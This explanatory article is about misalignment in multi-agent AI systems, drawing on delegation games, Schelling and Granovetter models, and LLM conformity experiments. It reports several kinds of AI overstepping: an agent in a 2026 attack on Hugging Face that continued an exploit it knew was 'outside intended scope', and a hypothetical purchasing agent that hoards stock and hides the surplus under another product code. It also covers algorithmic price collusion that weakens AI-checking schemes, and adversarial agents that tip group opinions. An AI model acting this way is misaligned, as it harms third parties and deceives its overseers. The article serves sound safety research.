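# Misaligned agents and misaligned systems: where misalignment lies in societies of AI

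## What separates a misaligned agent from a misaligned system?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people intend or value. Research on it has mostly dealt with a single model and the people who use it. Companies are now putting more AI systems to work alongside one another, and a group of systems can produce a result that nobody intended even when every member passes its own tests. Researchers call this misalignment, as they do when a single model is at fault, and the two cases can look the same from the outside.

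Suppose a hospital group gives an AI purchasing agent the job of keeping an antibiotic in stock at low cost. In training, its developers rewarded it for the number of units on the shelf, so it learned to stockpile. It buys the wholesaler's whole supply and files the surplus under another product code so that nobody cancels the orders. Within a week, a dozen clinics elsewhere in the region have run out of the antibiotic.

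Now suppose forty clinics each have a purchasing agent instructed to keep two weeks' supply of an antibiotic. One delivery comes late, and a few agents raise their orders slightly, as a careful human buyer might. The wholesaler's published stock level drops, the other agents respond by ordering early, and the stock drops further. Within a week, a dozen clinics have run out of the antibiotic. Every agent followed its instructions, and any clinic manager who read the log would have approved each order.

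A better agent in place of the hoarder ends the first shortage. In the second, replacing any one of the forty changes almost nothing.

### What counts as misalignment

A model is a trained neural network that turns an input, such as text, into an output. An AI agent is a model with tools, instructions and a task, acting over many steps. Many agents can run on the same model, so the forty purchasing agents might all be copies of one model.

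An agent is misaligned relative to some standard, called its alignment target. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adopts a list of possible targets from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict, as when an agent follows an instruction exactly but damages the interests of the person who gave it.

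Großmann also argues that an outcome alone cannot show whether an agent was misaligned. Unless someone specifies the target beforehand, people can later call almost any harm "unintended", and the charge of misalignment becomes impossible to refute. Negligence law similarly judges an act by what a person could have known at the time. If an AI system had invented the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2000, its developers could reasonably have called the system aligned. A rule that judged by consequences could relabel it misaligned decades later if Transformers came to do severe harm. Whether a shelf is empty or full therefore does not establish whether a purchasing agent was misaligned.

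Agent-level misalignment is a disposition of an individual model or agent to act against its alignment target. Incompetence alone doesn't count, so an agent that merely miscounts boxes is not misaligned in this sense. System-level misalignment occurs when the aggregate behaviour of interacting agents or institutions departs from a stated target, and the departure is not explained by any member aiming for it. For example, the target for the region's clinics might be that every clinic can fill its prescriptions. It is much less clear where such a target comes from when no single person or agent holds the collective's goal.

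The more we require of an aligned agent, the fewer ways a system of aligned agents can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines "alignment" narrowly. An agent is aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organization it works for. The report notes that some writers use the word more broadly, for systems that do good. By that broader definition, the forty agents look less clearly aligned, since an agent that served patients everywhere might have ordered less. Even then, the system could still fail, because an agent that cannot see the other thirty-nine orders cannot know when to order less.

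"Individually aligned" means only that an agent met a stated target when tested alone. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that a finite set of observations cannot, in general, certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. When a study reports that aligned agents produced a misaligned group, its finding therefore depends on how well the test measured each agent's alignment.

### Control and cooperation

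Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, put the two levels into mathematics. In a delegation game each principal hands every decision to one agent, and the agents then play against or alongside one another. Control concerns how well an agent serves its own principal. Cooperation concerns how well the agents do together. Each divides again into alignment (do the players have similar preferences?) and capability (how good are they at satisfying them?), which makes four measures. For the alignment of one agent with its principal the formula is

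IA = 1 − ½ ‖û − u‖,

where û and u are the principal's and the agent's payoffs after rescaling to a common unit. Identical preferences score 1 and exactly opposite preferences score 0.

In the running example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beach road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beach road, but if both pick the same road, each loses 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does (3 against 2 if the other car takes the autobahn, 6 against 0 if it takes the beach road). So both take it, and each gets 3. If they had split up, the average would have been 4, and by taking turns over many trips, each passenger could have got that average. If the passengers' preferences match the cars', control is perfect here and the loss comes entirely from the interaction.

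The loss in this example is small, but it can be much larger in other games. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents, with two actions each, can face a game whose only equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone) loses nearly everything. The shortfall can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between every player's best and worst payoffs. They also prove that this can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical to one another's. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often real agents face such games. In the small random games the researchers generated, the principals' welfare rose on average with each of the four measures, including the agents' alignment.

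Another of their results matters most for the distinction: even when any three of the measures are fixed, the fourth can take any value, depending on the game. So how well agents serve their own principals does not determine how well the agents fit together.

### Four combinations

If agents and systems can each meet or miss their targets, there are four cases.

| | The system meets its target | The system misses its target |
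|---|---|---|
| **Each agent meets its target when tested alone** | Drivers with the same habit clear the road for an ambulance | Drivers with opposite habits block it |
| **At least one agent does not** | A purchasing agent tries to hoard, and a cap on orders stops it | The same agent works without a cap and empties the wholesaler |

The ambulance cases come from an experiment by Hammond and colleagues. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 further on US traffic rules, which had drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which had them pull left. A separate model described a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind, and each copy chose a manoeuvre. The mixed pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Each specially trained copy followed the rules it had learned, but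 whether that makes it aligned depends on the target. A driver who follows Indian rules on an American road satisfies one standard and breaks another. The experiment is also very simple, as its designers say, because it used text descriptions in place of sensors and steering.

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) makes a broader claim about the same cell of the table, that alignment "does not compose by default." According to the paper, an organization of aligned agents is aligned only if its designers divide and coordinate the work in a way that preserves the constraints on the whole organization.

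The lower left cell deserves more attention than it gets, because much of safety engineering aims to put systems there. A spending limit or a second signature may keep the shelves full elsewhere, even though it does not make a bad purchasing agent good. Using one AI system to check another's work relies on the same idea. How long such an arrangement can hold is uncertain. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models a population of agents whose preferences mutate and which must interact to get anything done, to study whether the group can stay aligned after some members become misaligned. The paper compares two types of constitution (written principles that guide the agents' choices), and alignment eventually collapses in the model under both.

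A case in the lower right cell may still be an agent-level failure with wide effects, because the table records only whether the system hit its target. An uncapped hoarder that causes a shortage is one example, since its own aim explains the result. In other cases, both the agent and the system may contribute. In the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent knew that it was overstepping and described the exploit in its recorded reasoning as "outside intended scope". Großmann, who quotes the record, adds that the agent went on anyway, giving as its reasons that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing it.

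### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by whether the people in charge want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

When people want agents to cooperate and the agents have the same objective, the failure is miscoordination. The ambulance is an example, since both drivers would rather let it through. Agents have the same objective when they have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that each want the only available prize have symmetrical but different objectives, because each prefers the outcome where it gets the prize.

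Conflict is the failure to cooperate when objectives overlap only in part. It includes not just fighting but any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in GovSim, a set of simulations in which models share a fishery, a pasture or a capacity to absorb pollution, and even the best model kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. The scheme excludes completely opposed objectives, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because they leave nothing to cooperate about.

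Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. Hammond and colleagues, citing work by Assad and colleagues, report that margins rose by 28% in markets with two petrol stations after German stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. A station owner might have no complaint about such an algorithm, but drivers pay more. Collusion also threatens the checking schemes in the lower left cell, which depend on the checker and the checked having different objectives.

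Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in both cases the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, and a more capable agent pursues its objective more effectively.

### From structural risk to multi-agent risk

The idea is older than language-model agents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that most analysts in the policy debate divided the dangers into misuse, in which a person applies AI to bad ends, and accident, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one person or machine that could have acted otherwise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structure, meaning the way a technology changes the incentives and surroundings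 of everyone who must decide. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one much-debated reading, the trains ran exactly as planned, but their interlocking timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization and so helped to bring on the First World War.

The structural view assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. With an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. The replacement test applied to the purchasing agents above follows the same reasoning. But a shortage caused by forty hoarders would also persist if only one of them were repaired, so one also has to look at what the agents were aiming at.

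Structural risk includes more than system-level misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include the danger that AI-assisted surveillance might expose a country's nuclear missiles and tempt frightened governments to strike first, which involves no interaction between AI agents. The later work narrows the subject to what such agents do to one another. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) separate three things that an agent in a group must align with: the shared task, human values, and its own user's preferences. They imagine agents for a charity, two governments and a haulage firm delivering medical aid after an earthquake. All four share the task, but the charity wants aid to go by need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the firm wants to keep costs down. The agents may agree on a plan that delivers the aid but distributes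 it unjustly.

In 2026 the argument became more experimental and broader in scope. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) argues that the morally important dynamics are in the interactions between agents, a level largely missing from the alignment debate. Other writers extend the concern to whole institutions that come to depend on AI to operate and gradually stop being accountable to people.

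### What the level decides

The distinction between a misaligned agent and a misaligned system matters first for deciding what to test. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. They describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which single models, asked to write vulnerable code, succeeded less than 3% of the time. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them succeeded together 43% of the time when each was given the parts of the task it would do. A human attacker divides the work in that scenario, so it is a case of misuse, but testing either model alone would still miss the danger.

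Responsibility is harder to assign when harm comes from a system of agents than when it comes from a single agent. Liability often depends on who failed to take reasonable care, and even with one agent it can be unclear whether its developer or its user should have foreseen the harm. With several agents, a court must also divide the blame. Hammond and colleagues point to an existing rule, joint and several liability, that could help with this once courts have settled who should have foreseen the harm. It lets an injured person claim the full sum from any one of the parties at fault. The words used to describe the harm also affect who is blamed. In a comment under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person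 or organization was in the wrong. A company whose agents misbehave therefore has a motive to prefer the structural description.

Misaligned agents and misaligned systems can also need different repairs. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors', so better vision would not have saved her. Some system-level repairs don't change the agents. If AI traders in a prediction market herd after early bets, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that the platform could delay publishing the overall positions. In the antibiotic example, retraining would have fixed the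 hoarding agent but done little for the forty clinics, whose agents were already following sensible instructions. A cap on orders would have helped in both cases.

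## How can reasonable individual choices add up to a bad result?

Social scientists studied outcomes that nobody chose long before anyone deployed AI agents. For example, when many households save more at the same time, they can cause a recession that none of them wanted. Similarly, each of the forty purchasing agents that emptied the wholesaler was reacting to a stock level that the others' orders had lowered. To predict what a group will do, we therefore need to know both what each member wants and how each member's choice changes the situation for the rest.

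### Schelling's checkerboard

The best-known model of this kind is in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), where the economist Thomas Schelling asked how much separation between Black and white Americans could result from households choosing where to live, without anyone organizing it. He worked by hand, and told readers they could check his results in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

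Schelling's grid had 13 rows and 16 columns. He placed 138 counters of two colours on it at random and left the remaining third of the squares empty. Each counter stood for a household, and its neighbours were the households on the eight squares around it. Every household wanted at least half of its neighbours to share its colour. Schelling took the dissatisfied households one at a time and moved each to the nearest empty square that met this demand. Each move changed the mix of colours around both the old square and the new one, so it could make a satisfied household dissatisfied, and that household would then move too. He continued until no household wanted to move.

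At the start, households of one colour had on average 53% of their neighbours in their own colour, and households of the other colour had 46%. Forty-three of the 138 households were dissatisfied. By the end, the averages had risen to about 83% and 80%, and the share of households with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from about 10% to about 40%. In that run, Schelling worked outwards from the centre of the grid. When he began at the top left corner instead, the final share was two-thirds.

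Alternating the two colours like the squares of a chessboard would also have satisfied everyone's preferences, because half of each household's neighbours would have been its own colour. But no household is trying to produce a pattern. When a household moves, it makes its old area slightly less attractive to others of its colour and its new area slightly more attractive to them, and it takes neither effect into account.

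Small changes in the demand have a large effect. When each household required only about a third of its neighbours to be like itself, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. When each required half, the ratio was about 4 to 1 or higher. With a higher demand, more households are dissatisfied at the start. Those that move also go to places with more of their own colour, and each move makes more of the previously content households dissatisfied.

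The final map does not reliably show what the households wanted. In another run, they did not mind the other colour at all, and each wanted only three neighbours of its own colour among the eight surrounding squares. At the end, about 75% of neighbours were alike and 38% of households had no neighbour of the other colour. This is close to the result when every household insisted that half its neighbours be its own colour.

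### When more tolerance makes things worse

Schelling's second model has a single neighbourhood with a fixed boundary. A household lives there as long as the ratio of the other colour to its own stays below a personal limit. Suppose there are 100 white households and 50 Black ones. In each group the most tolerant household accepts two of the other colour for every one of its own, the least tolerant accepts none, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The 25 most tolerant households of each colour could live together within their limits. But some white households outside would also be content there, so they move in. The new ratio is too high for a few Black households, who leave, and their departure makes the ratio worse for those who stay, until the neighbourhood is all white. No mixture is stable in this example, and a different start could have made the neighbourhood all Black.

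The same thing happens even if every household prefers a mixed area, as long as each has a limit on how outnumbered it is willing to be.

Raising the limits doesn't always help. Suppose the most tolerant household in each group now accepts five to one, and the rest are again spread evenly down to zero. With 100 white and 50 Black households there is still no stable mixture, because white households keep arriving until the Black ones leave. But if only 40 white households may enter, a mixture of about 40 and 40 lasts. Schelling points out that the cap has the same effect as having 60 of the white households refuse to live near any Black household, because either way those 60 stay away. Making them more tolerant would therefore destroy the mixture. The result for the group can get worse when some members' attitudes improve and nothing else changes.

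In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), Schelling extended this way of thinking to many other situations. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his critical-mass models cover seminar attendance, applause, jaywalking, bank runs and revolutions, in which people are more willing to do something when enough others do it. His main finding was that the same preferences can support several stable outcomes. The same department can fill a seminar every week because people expect others to come, or leave it empty every week because they don't.

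### Two nearly identical crowds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) applied Schelling's idea of a personal limit to any choice between two options. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as more people join, so a cautious person may join later than a reckless one.

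Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. Newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ in only one person's threshold.

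The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(1%) is 2%, so the riot grows. In the second, F(1%) is 1%, so it stops at once.

This can also happen when the thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around an average of 25. When the thresholds vary little, only a few people riot. The number rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation, a measure of spread, increases to about 12.2. Just beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100, even though the average person is no more willing to riot than before.

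Chance can have the same effect. Suppose 1% of a city's population has each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. If a crowd had exactly one person at each threshold, everyone would riot. But a random crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0%, and a further 14% chance of containing exactly one person with a threshold of 0% and nobody with a threshold of 1%. So about half of all crowds would have at most one rioter. Two such cities, or one city on two evenings, could have opposite outcomes even though their populations are alike.

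### Efficient markets with random traders

Can a group of poor decision-makers still produce a good result? The economist Shyam Sunder came across a case while teaching a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recounts how his students, six buyers and six sellers, first traded with one another in a double auction, where buyers make bids, sellers name asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

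Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode then filled the same market with twelve copies of a simple program. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the item was worth to it. The program had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximize its profit. Even so, the market captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and published the result in 1993.

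The auction rules mostly explain this. Gains are lost when an item goes to a buyer who values it less than another buyer does. The less a buyer values the item, the less often its random bids will be the highest, so large losses are rare and the more common ones are small. Sunder reports that in a simplified version of the market, expected efficiency can fall to zero when goods go to buyers at random. Making offers binding and giving priority to the best ones raises the minimum to 75%, and letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises it to 81%.

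In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this reading. They conclude that the ban on loss-making offers, which Gode and Sunder had treated as a budget limit imposed by the market, describes the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. No market organizer could enforce such a limit, because none knows what an item is worth to each buyer. When Gode and Sunder removed the ban, the market stopped being efficient. Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices varied about five times as much as in markets with human traders, so they did not really converge.

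Sunder answers that refusing to make a loss is an extremely weak form of self-interest. That is fair, but the objection still refutes the stronger claim that good rules alone are enough, because the traders need to follow one sensible rule themselves. Even so, an efficient market does not prove that its members are clever or public-spirited. Efficiency is also a narrow kind of success, because it measures the traders' total gains and not how they are divided.

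### How far to trust such models

The result of a model this simple may depend on some detail of its rules. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2009) studied double auctions with random traders and varied the resampling rule, which governs when traders draw new offers. When LiCalzi and colleagues repeated Gode and Sunder's simulations, they found that the results depended crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's procedure.

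Schelling's model has the same weakness to a lesser degree. He found that the order of moves changed where particular households ended up but had little effect on the overall pattern. Widening the neighbourhood beyond eight squares weakened the separation, at least when demands were moderate. He also warned that his samples were small and that his percentages applied only to an artificial board. Hayes (2013, *American Scientist*) notes that researchers later explored dozens of variants by computer but could prove little about the model, not even whether it always reaches a stable state.

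In Granovetter's model, one threshold in a hundred can decide the outcome, so forecasting a riot would require knowing every threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in what individuals do can make the group less sensitive to its exact composition, and so more predictable. In the second crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might occasionally join a single rioter on impulse, and the riot could then spread.

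The evidence from real cities is weaker than the mathematics. The online notebook *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it had anything to do with how racial segregation arose in the United States. Schelling himself left out organized discrimination and income differences, and he accepted that both might matter more than the process he studied. Granovetter tried to connect his model to data on American riots in the 1960s, which were more numerous in cities with larger Black populations. If each incident has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a city with one incident will avoid a large riot 90% of the time and a city with ten only 35%, even if people in both are equally ready to riot. This explanation fits the data, but others might too.

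The models' defenders can reasonably answer that their claim is about what is possible. If mild preferences can produce strong separation, then strong separation alone does not prove strong preferences. To show that a particular city or group of AI agents got its result this way, we would need evidence about how its members actually respond to one another.

### From crowds to AI agents

That evidence should be easier to get for AI agents than for people, because an experimenter can restart the same agents as often as the budget allows. To find an agent's threshold, the experimenter can tell it that one other agent has ordered early, then two, then three, and record when it follows. Researchers have begun to use similar methods to measure how strongly AI agents follow a majority.

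AI agents can also be more alike than the people in a crowd. Granovetter's riot spreads because people vary, with each new rioter tipping the next most cautious person. A hundred copies of one model with the same instructions might all have a threshold of 25. One reckless agent could not start a cascade, and neither could 24, but if 25 acted at once, the other 75 would all follow in a single step. Copies are also more likely than people to act at once, since a misleading message that fools one may fool many. So uniformity could protect a group against one reckless agent while leaving it exposed to a shared mistake. In practice, copies are not perfectly uniform, because they may receive different instructions or see different information, and a language model's answers usually contain some randomness.

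Developers can also edit an agent's motives, which is rarely possible with a crowd of people. In Schelling's grid, lowering every household's demand from a half to a third would prevent most of the separation. But a developer who tested a single household would find nothing wrong and have no reason to make the change. Changing only some of the agents is also risky, as the case of the 60 intolerant households illustrates. If the forty clinics bought their purchasing agents from several companies and only one company made its agents more patient, the rush could continue and that company's customers might run out first.

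Changing the rules may be more practical. A city cannot easily redesign its housing market, but a company that runs a trading platform can decide how many agents may enter and whether to match offers immediately or collect them first. Sunder notes that collecting bids and asks before matching them can make an auction more efficient, but adjustment is slower. The cap on orders in the antibiotic example works like Schelling's limit of 40 households. The finding by LiCalzi and colleagues suggests that a detail that looks harmless may matter, which is a reason to test such rules before relying on them.

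The analogy is weakest where AI agents can plan and talk. The households in Schelling's model react only to their present neighbours, but real residents also react to what they expect to happen. Schelling describes a neighbourhood of about 700 houses where the sale of a third house to a Black family in 1955 convinced everyone that the area would become mixed. Three years later, Black families owned more than half of the houses. White residents were responding partly to a forecast, and their response helped make it true. AI agents that can predict one another could likewise set off a rush before any shortage exists.

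Agents that can send messages could also agree to ration a scarce drug, an outcome no single agent could bring about. But sellers could use the same ability to keep prices high. Gode and Sunder's random traders had no way to do that, so their efficient market is evidence that good rules can produce good results even when members are foolish. It is much weaker evidence about markets whose members are capable enough to work together against everyone else.

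## Can AI agents that copy one another drift from their own defaults?

AI agents can influence one another without exchanging messages if each can see what the others have chosen. A coding agent sees which functions other agents have already used, and a purchasing agent may see how many clinics have ordered early. If agents tend to copy what they see, a group could settle on an option that few of its members would have chosen alone. Since 2024, researchers have measured how strongly language models copy a majority, and whether this can outweigh a model's default, the option it tends to pick when nothing influences its choice.

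### Fifty agents and a hundred opinion pairs

The main experiment in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* used groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". A program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The program repeated this until the agents had had many chances to change their answers. Agents had no memory, so they did not know what they had supported before. The prompt did not ask for agreement and offered no reward for it. The researchers tested nine models on 100 opinion pairs. Most pairs were political, but six were about everyday preferences such as pizza or pasta.

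One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, started evenly split, they consistently moved to gender self-identification. The researchers then ran other starting splits 25 times each. When 15 agents started on gender self-identification and 35 on biological sex classification, some runs ended on the first opinion and others on the second. When the split was 5 to 45, nearly every run ended on biological sex classification.

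The researchers call this last result collective misalignment. They define it as a group's departure, caused by its members' influence on one another, from the opinion the group reaches when it starts evenly split. The definition does not depend on which opinion is better. A developer might want its model to take neither side on gender classification, and whether a group's own habit can serve as an alignment target at all is a separate question. Agents that started evenly split did not drift away from the group's usual opinion. Something first had to put most of them on the other side, and they then failed to return to it.

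### The majority against the default

To explain when a group comes back, the researchers measured each model's response curve, the probability that one agent makes a choice as a function of what the others are doing. Let m be the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. It is 1 when everyone supports the first opinion, 0 when the group is evenly split, and −1 when everyone supports the second. For almost all models and pairs, the curve was close to

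P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

where P(m) is the probability that the agent picks the first opinion and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1.

The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent's choice is a coin toss whatever the others do, and at a high β even a slim majority nearly decides it. The number h is the agent's bias, positive if it leans towards the first opinion and negative if towards the second. The size of h is the size of the opposing majority needed to cancel this bias. For example, an agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when m is −0.2, meaning that 60% of the agents oppose its default.

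The curve plays the same role as F in Granovetter's riot model. F rises because people have different thresholds, but these agents are copies of one model, and their curve rises because each copy becomes more likely to pick an opinion as more of the others hold it. The same formula describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the other atoms and with an outside magnetic field. Results about magnets therefore apply to the agents as far as the formula fits.

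If support for the first opinion counts as 1 and support for the second as −1, an agent's average answer is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(β(m + h)). When this is higher than m, the group moves towards the first opinion, and when it is lower, towards the second. The group stops moving, apart from random fluctuations, when

m = tanh(β(m + h)).

When β is 1 or less, this equation has only one solution, on the side of the default. When β is above 1 and the bias is weak, there are three. In one, most agents hold the default, and in another, most oppose it. The third, between them, is a tipping point. A group that starts with more opposition to the default than at the tipping point moves to the state where most agents oppose their own default and stays there, so we can call it trapped.

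A stronger bias moves the trapped state and the tipping point closer together, until they merge and disappear. At the moment they merge, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) only touches the straight line m, so the two have the same slope. The slope of the line is 1 and the slope of the curve at that point is β(1 − m²). For a positive h this gives m = −√(1 − 1/β), and putting that value back into the equation and solving for h gives the boundary

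h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh reverses tanh. A group can be trapped if β is above 1 and the size of its bias is below h_c.

An example with invented values shows how sharp this boundary is. With β = 2, h_c is about 0.27. If h is 0.2, an agent facing an even split picks its default 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split moves almost entirely to the default. But if everyone starts on the other side, the group stays near m = −0.87, with about 47 of 50 agents opposing the default. It could escape by chance only if the number of agents holding the default rose from about 3 to about 14. If h is 0.3, an agent facing an even split picks its default 77% of the time, and the group returns to the default from any start. A tester who compared the two agents on an even split might dismiss the difference of eight percentage points as unimportant.

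### How many opinions can trap a group?

Over 60% of opinion pairs were inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. Gemini here means Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and ChatGPT means GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting, both of which are small, fast versions. To check the theory, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and started groups with about 95% of the agents opposing the default. Groups inside the boundary mostly stayed opposed, and those outside it mostly returned to the default.

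Some groups could not be trapped. On energy, the Gemma agents always returned to renewables, however few of them held that opinion at the start. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, also recovered their default on the gender pair that trapped Gemma. In general, groups were hard to trap when the model had a strong bias on the subject, and the most easily trapped groups had almost no bias. The percentages are therefore less alarming than they seem, since a group that barely prefers one option has not moved far from its default when it settles on the other.

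The percentages also depend on the list of pairs, which includes two nearly identical pairs about the right to die and at least three about guns, so 60% is not the chance that a typical question would trap a group. The prompt's wording matters too. Across five versions, the curve kept its S shape, but β and h changed enough that some pairs might cross the boundary.

The researchers expect the problem to grow as models improve, because more capable models tend to follow the majority more closely. Their comparison of larger and smaller models supports this only moderately. In all three model families, the larger model usually had a higher β, but the difference was large in only one, Qwen2.5. In the other two, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the larger model also had a slightly stronger bias, which makes a trap less likely. What happens with future models depends on whether β or the bias grows faster.

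### After the stubborn agents leave

Outside pressure could push a group past its tipping point. The researchers added stubborn agents, which supported one opinion whatever the others did, and later removed them. Thirty-five stubborn agents moved a group of 50 Gemma agents to supporting biological sex classification, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. On energy, the group went back to supporting renewables once the stubborn agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

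The researchers gradually varied the number of stubborn agents and their side, first in one direction and then in the other. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger earlier. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It occurs even though none of the agents remembers the stubborn ones, because each sees a list of opinions that those agents helped to shape and gives an answer that keeps the list much as it was.

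The paper's claim that small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a group holds for only some pairs. Fewer than 10% were enough in those cases, but another took 35 against 50. The critical number can be calculated from β and h, and the measured values agreed well with the prediction. In the invented example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to push a group of 50 away from its default but only about 3 on the side of the default to bring it back, so a trapped group may be easy to repair if someone notices.

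An attacker may not need to run many agents either. Each agent responds to the opinions on its list, even if the list is inaccurate, so a few agents that post very often could look like a majority. A forged list could even sway an agent working alone. Testing that agent by itself could reveal this weakness if the test included such a list.

### A preference that appears after two failures

The Gemma agents reached their default from an even start and needed a push to leave it. In other experiments, groups came to favour one option even though their members initially showed no preference. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly picked agents each chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points,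 and if not, both lost 50. The agents could see the results of their last five games, but their instructions never mentioned a wider group.

With all four models tested (three generations of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the whole group came to use one letter. The agents could agree without anyone choosing the letter for them, which is useful. But groups settled on some letters more often than others. When the list was the whole alphabet, groups settled on A because individual agents preferred it. When the list was ten letters without A, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 had no significant preference in their first game, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

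To find out why, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli cut the list to Q and M and recorded how an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B responded to each possible short history. In its first game it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to even to count as a preference. Averaged over the possible histories, the figure was 48.7% in the second game and 56.3% in the third. An agent that had just matched its partner nearly always kept its letter, and one that had failed to match in the first game nearly always switched. After two failures, however, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. This difference made M slightly more common and therefore the safer choice for other agents, and the imbalance grew until the whole group used M.

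Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in individuals, because studying isolated agents does not easily reveal the collective bias. The result also supports a narrower claim, that "individually unbiased" in this experiment means unbiased on the first move. Before playing any games, the agent was already disposed to respond unevenly to a pair of failures. The group created the situation in which this disposition mattered, but a single agent also showed it once the researchers gave it the relevant history.

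The same unevenness determined how hard it was to replace a convention once a group had settled on it. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter, like the stubborn agents above. In earlier experiments with people, it took about 25% of a group to overturn a convention. With language models, the share ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2, and it also depended on which letter the group was using. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. A single figure for the size of a dangerous minority would therefore be misleading.

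### Three agents or a thousand

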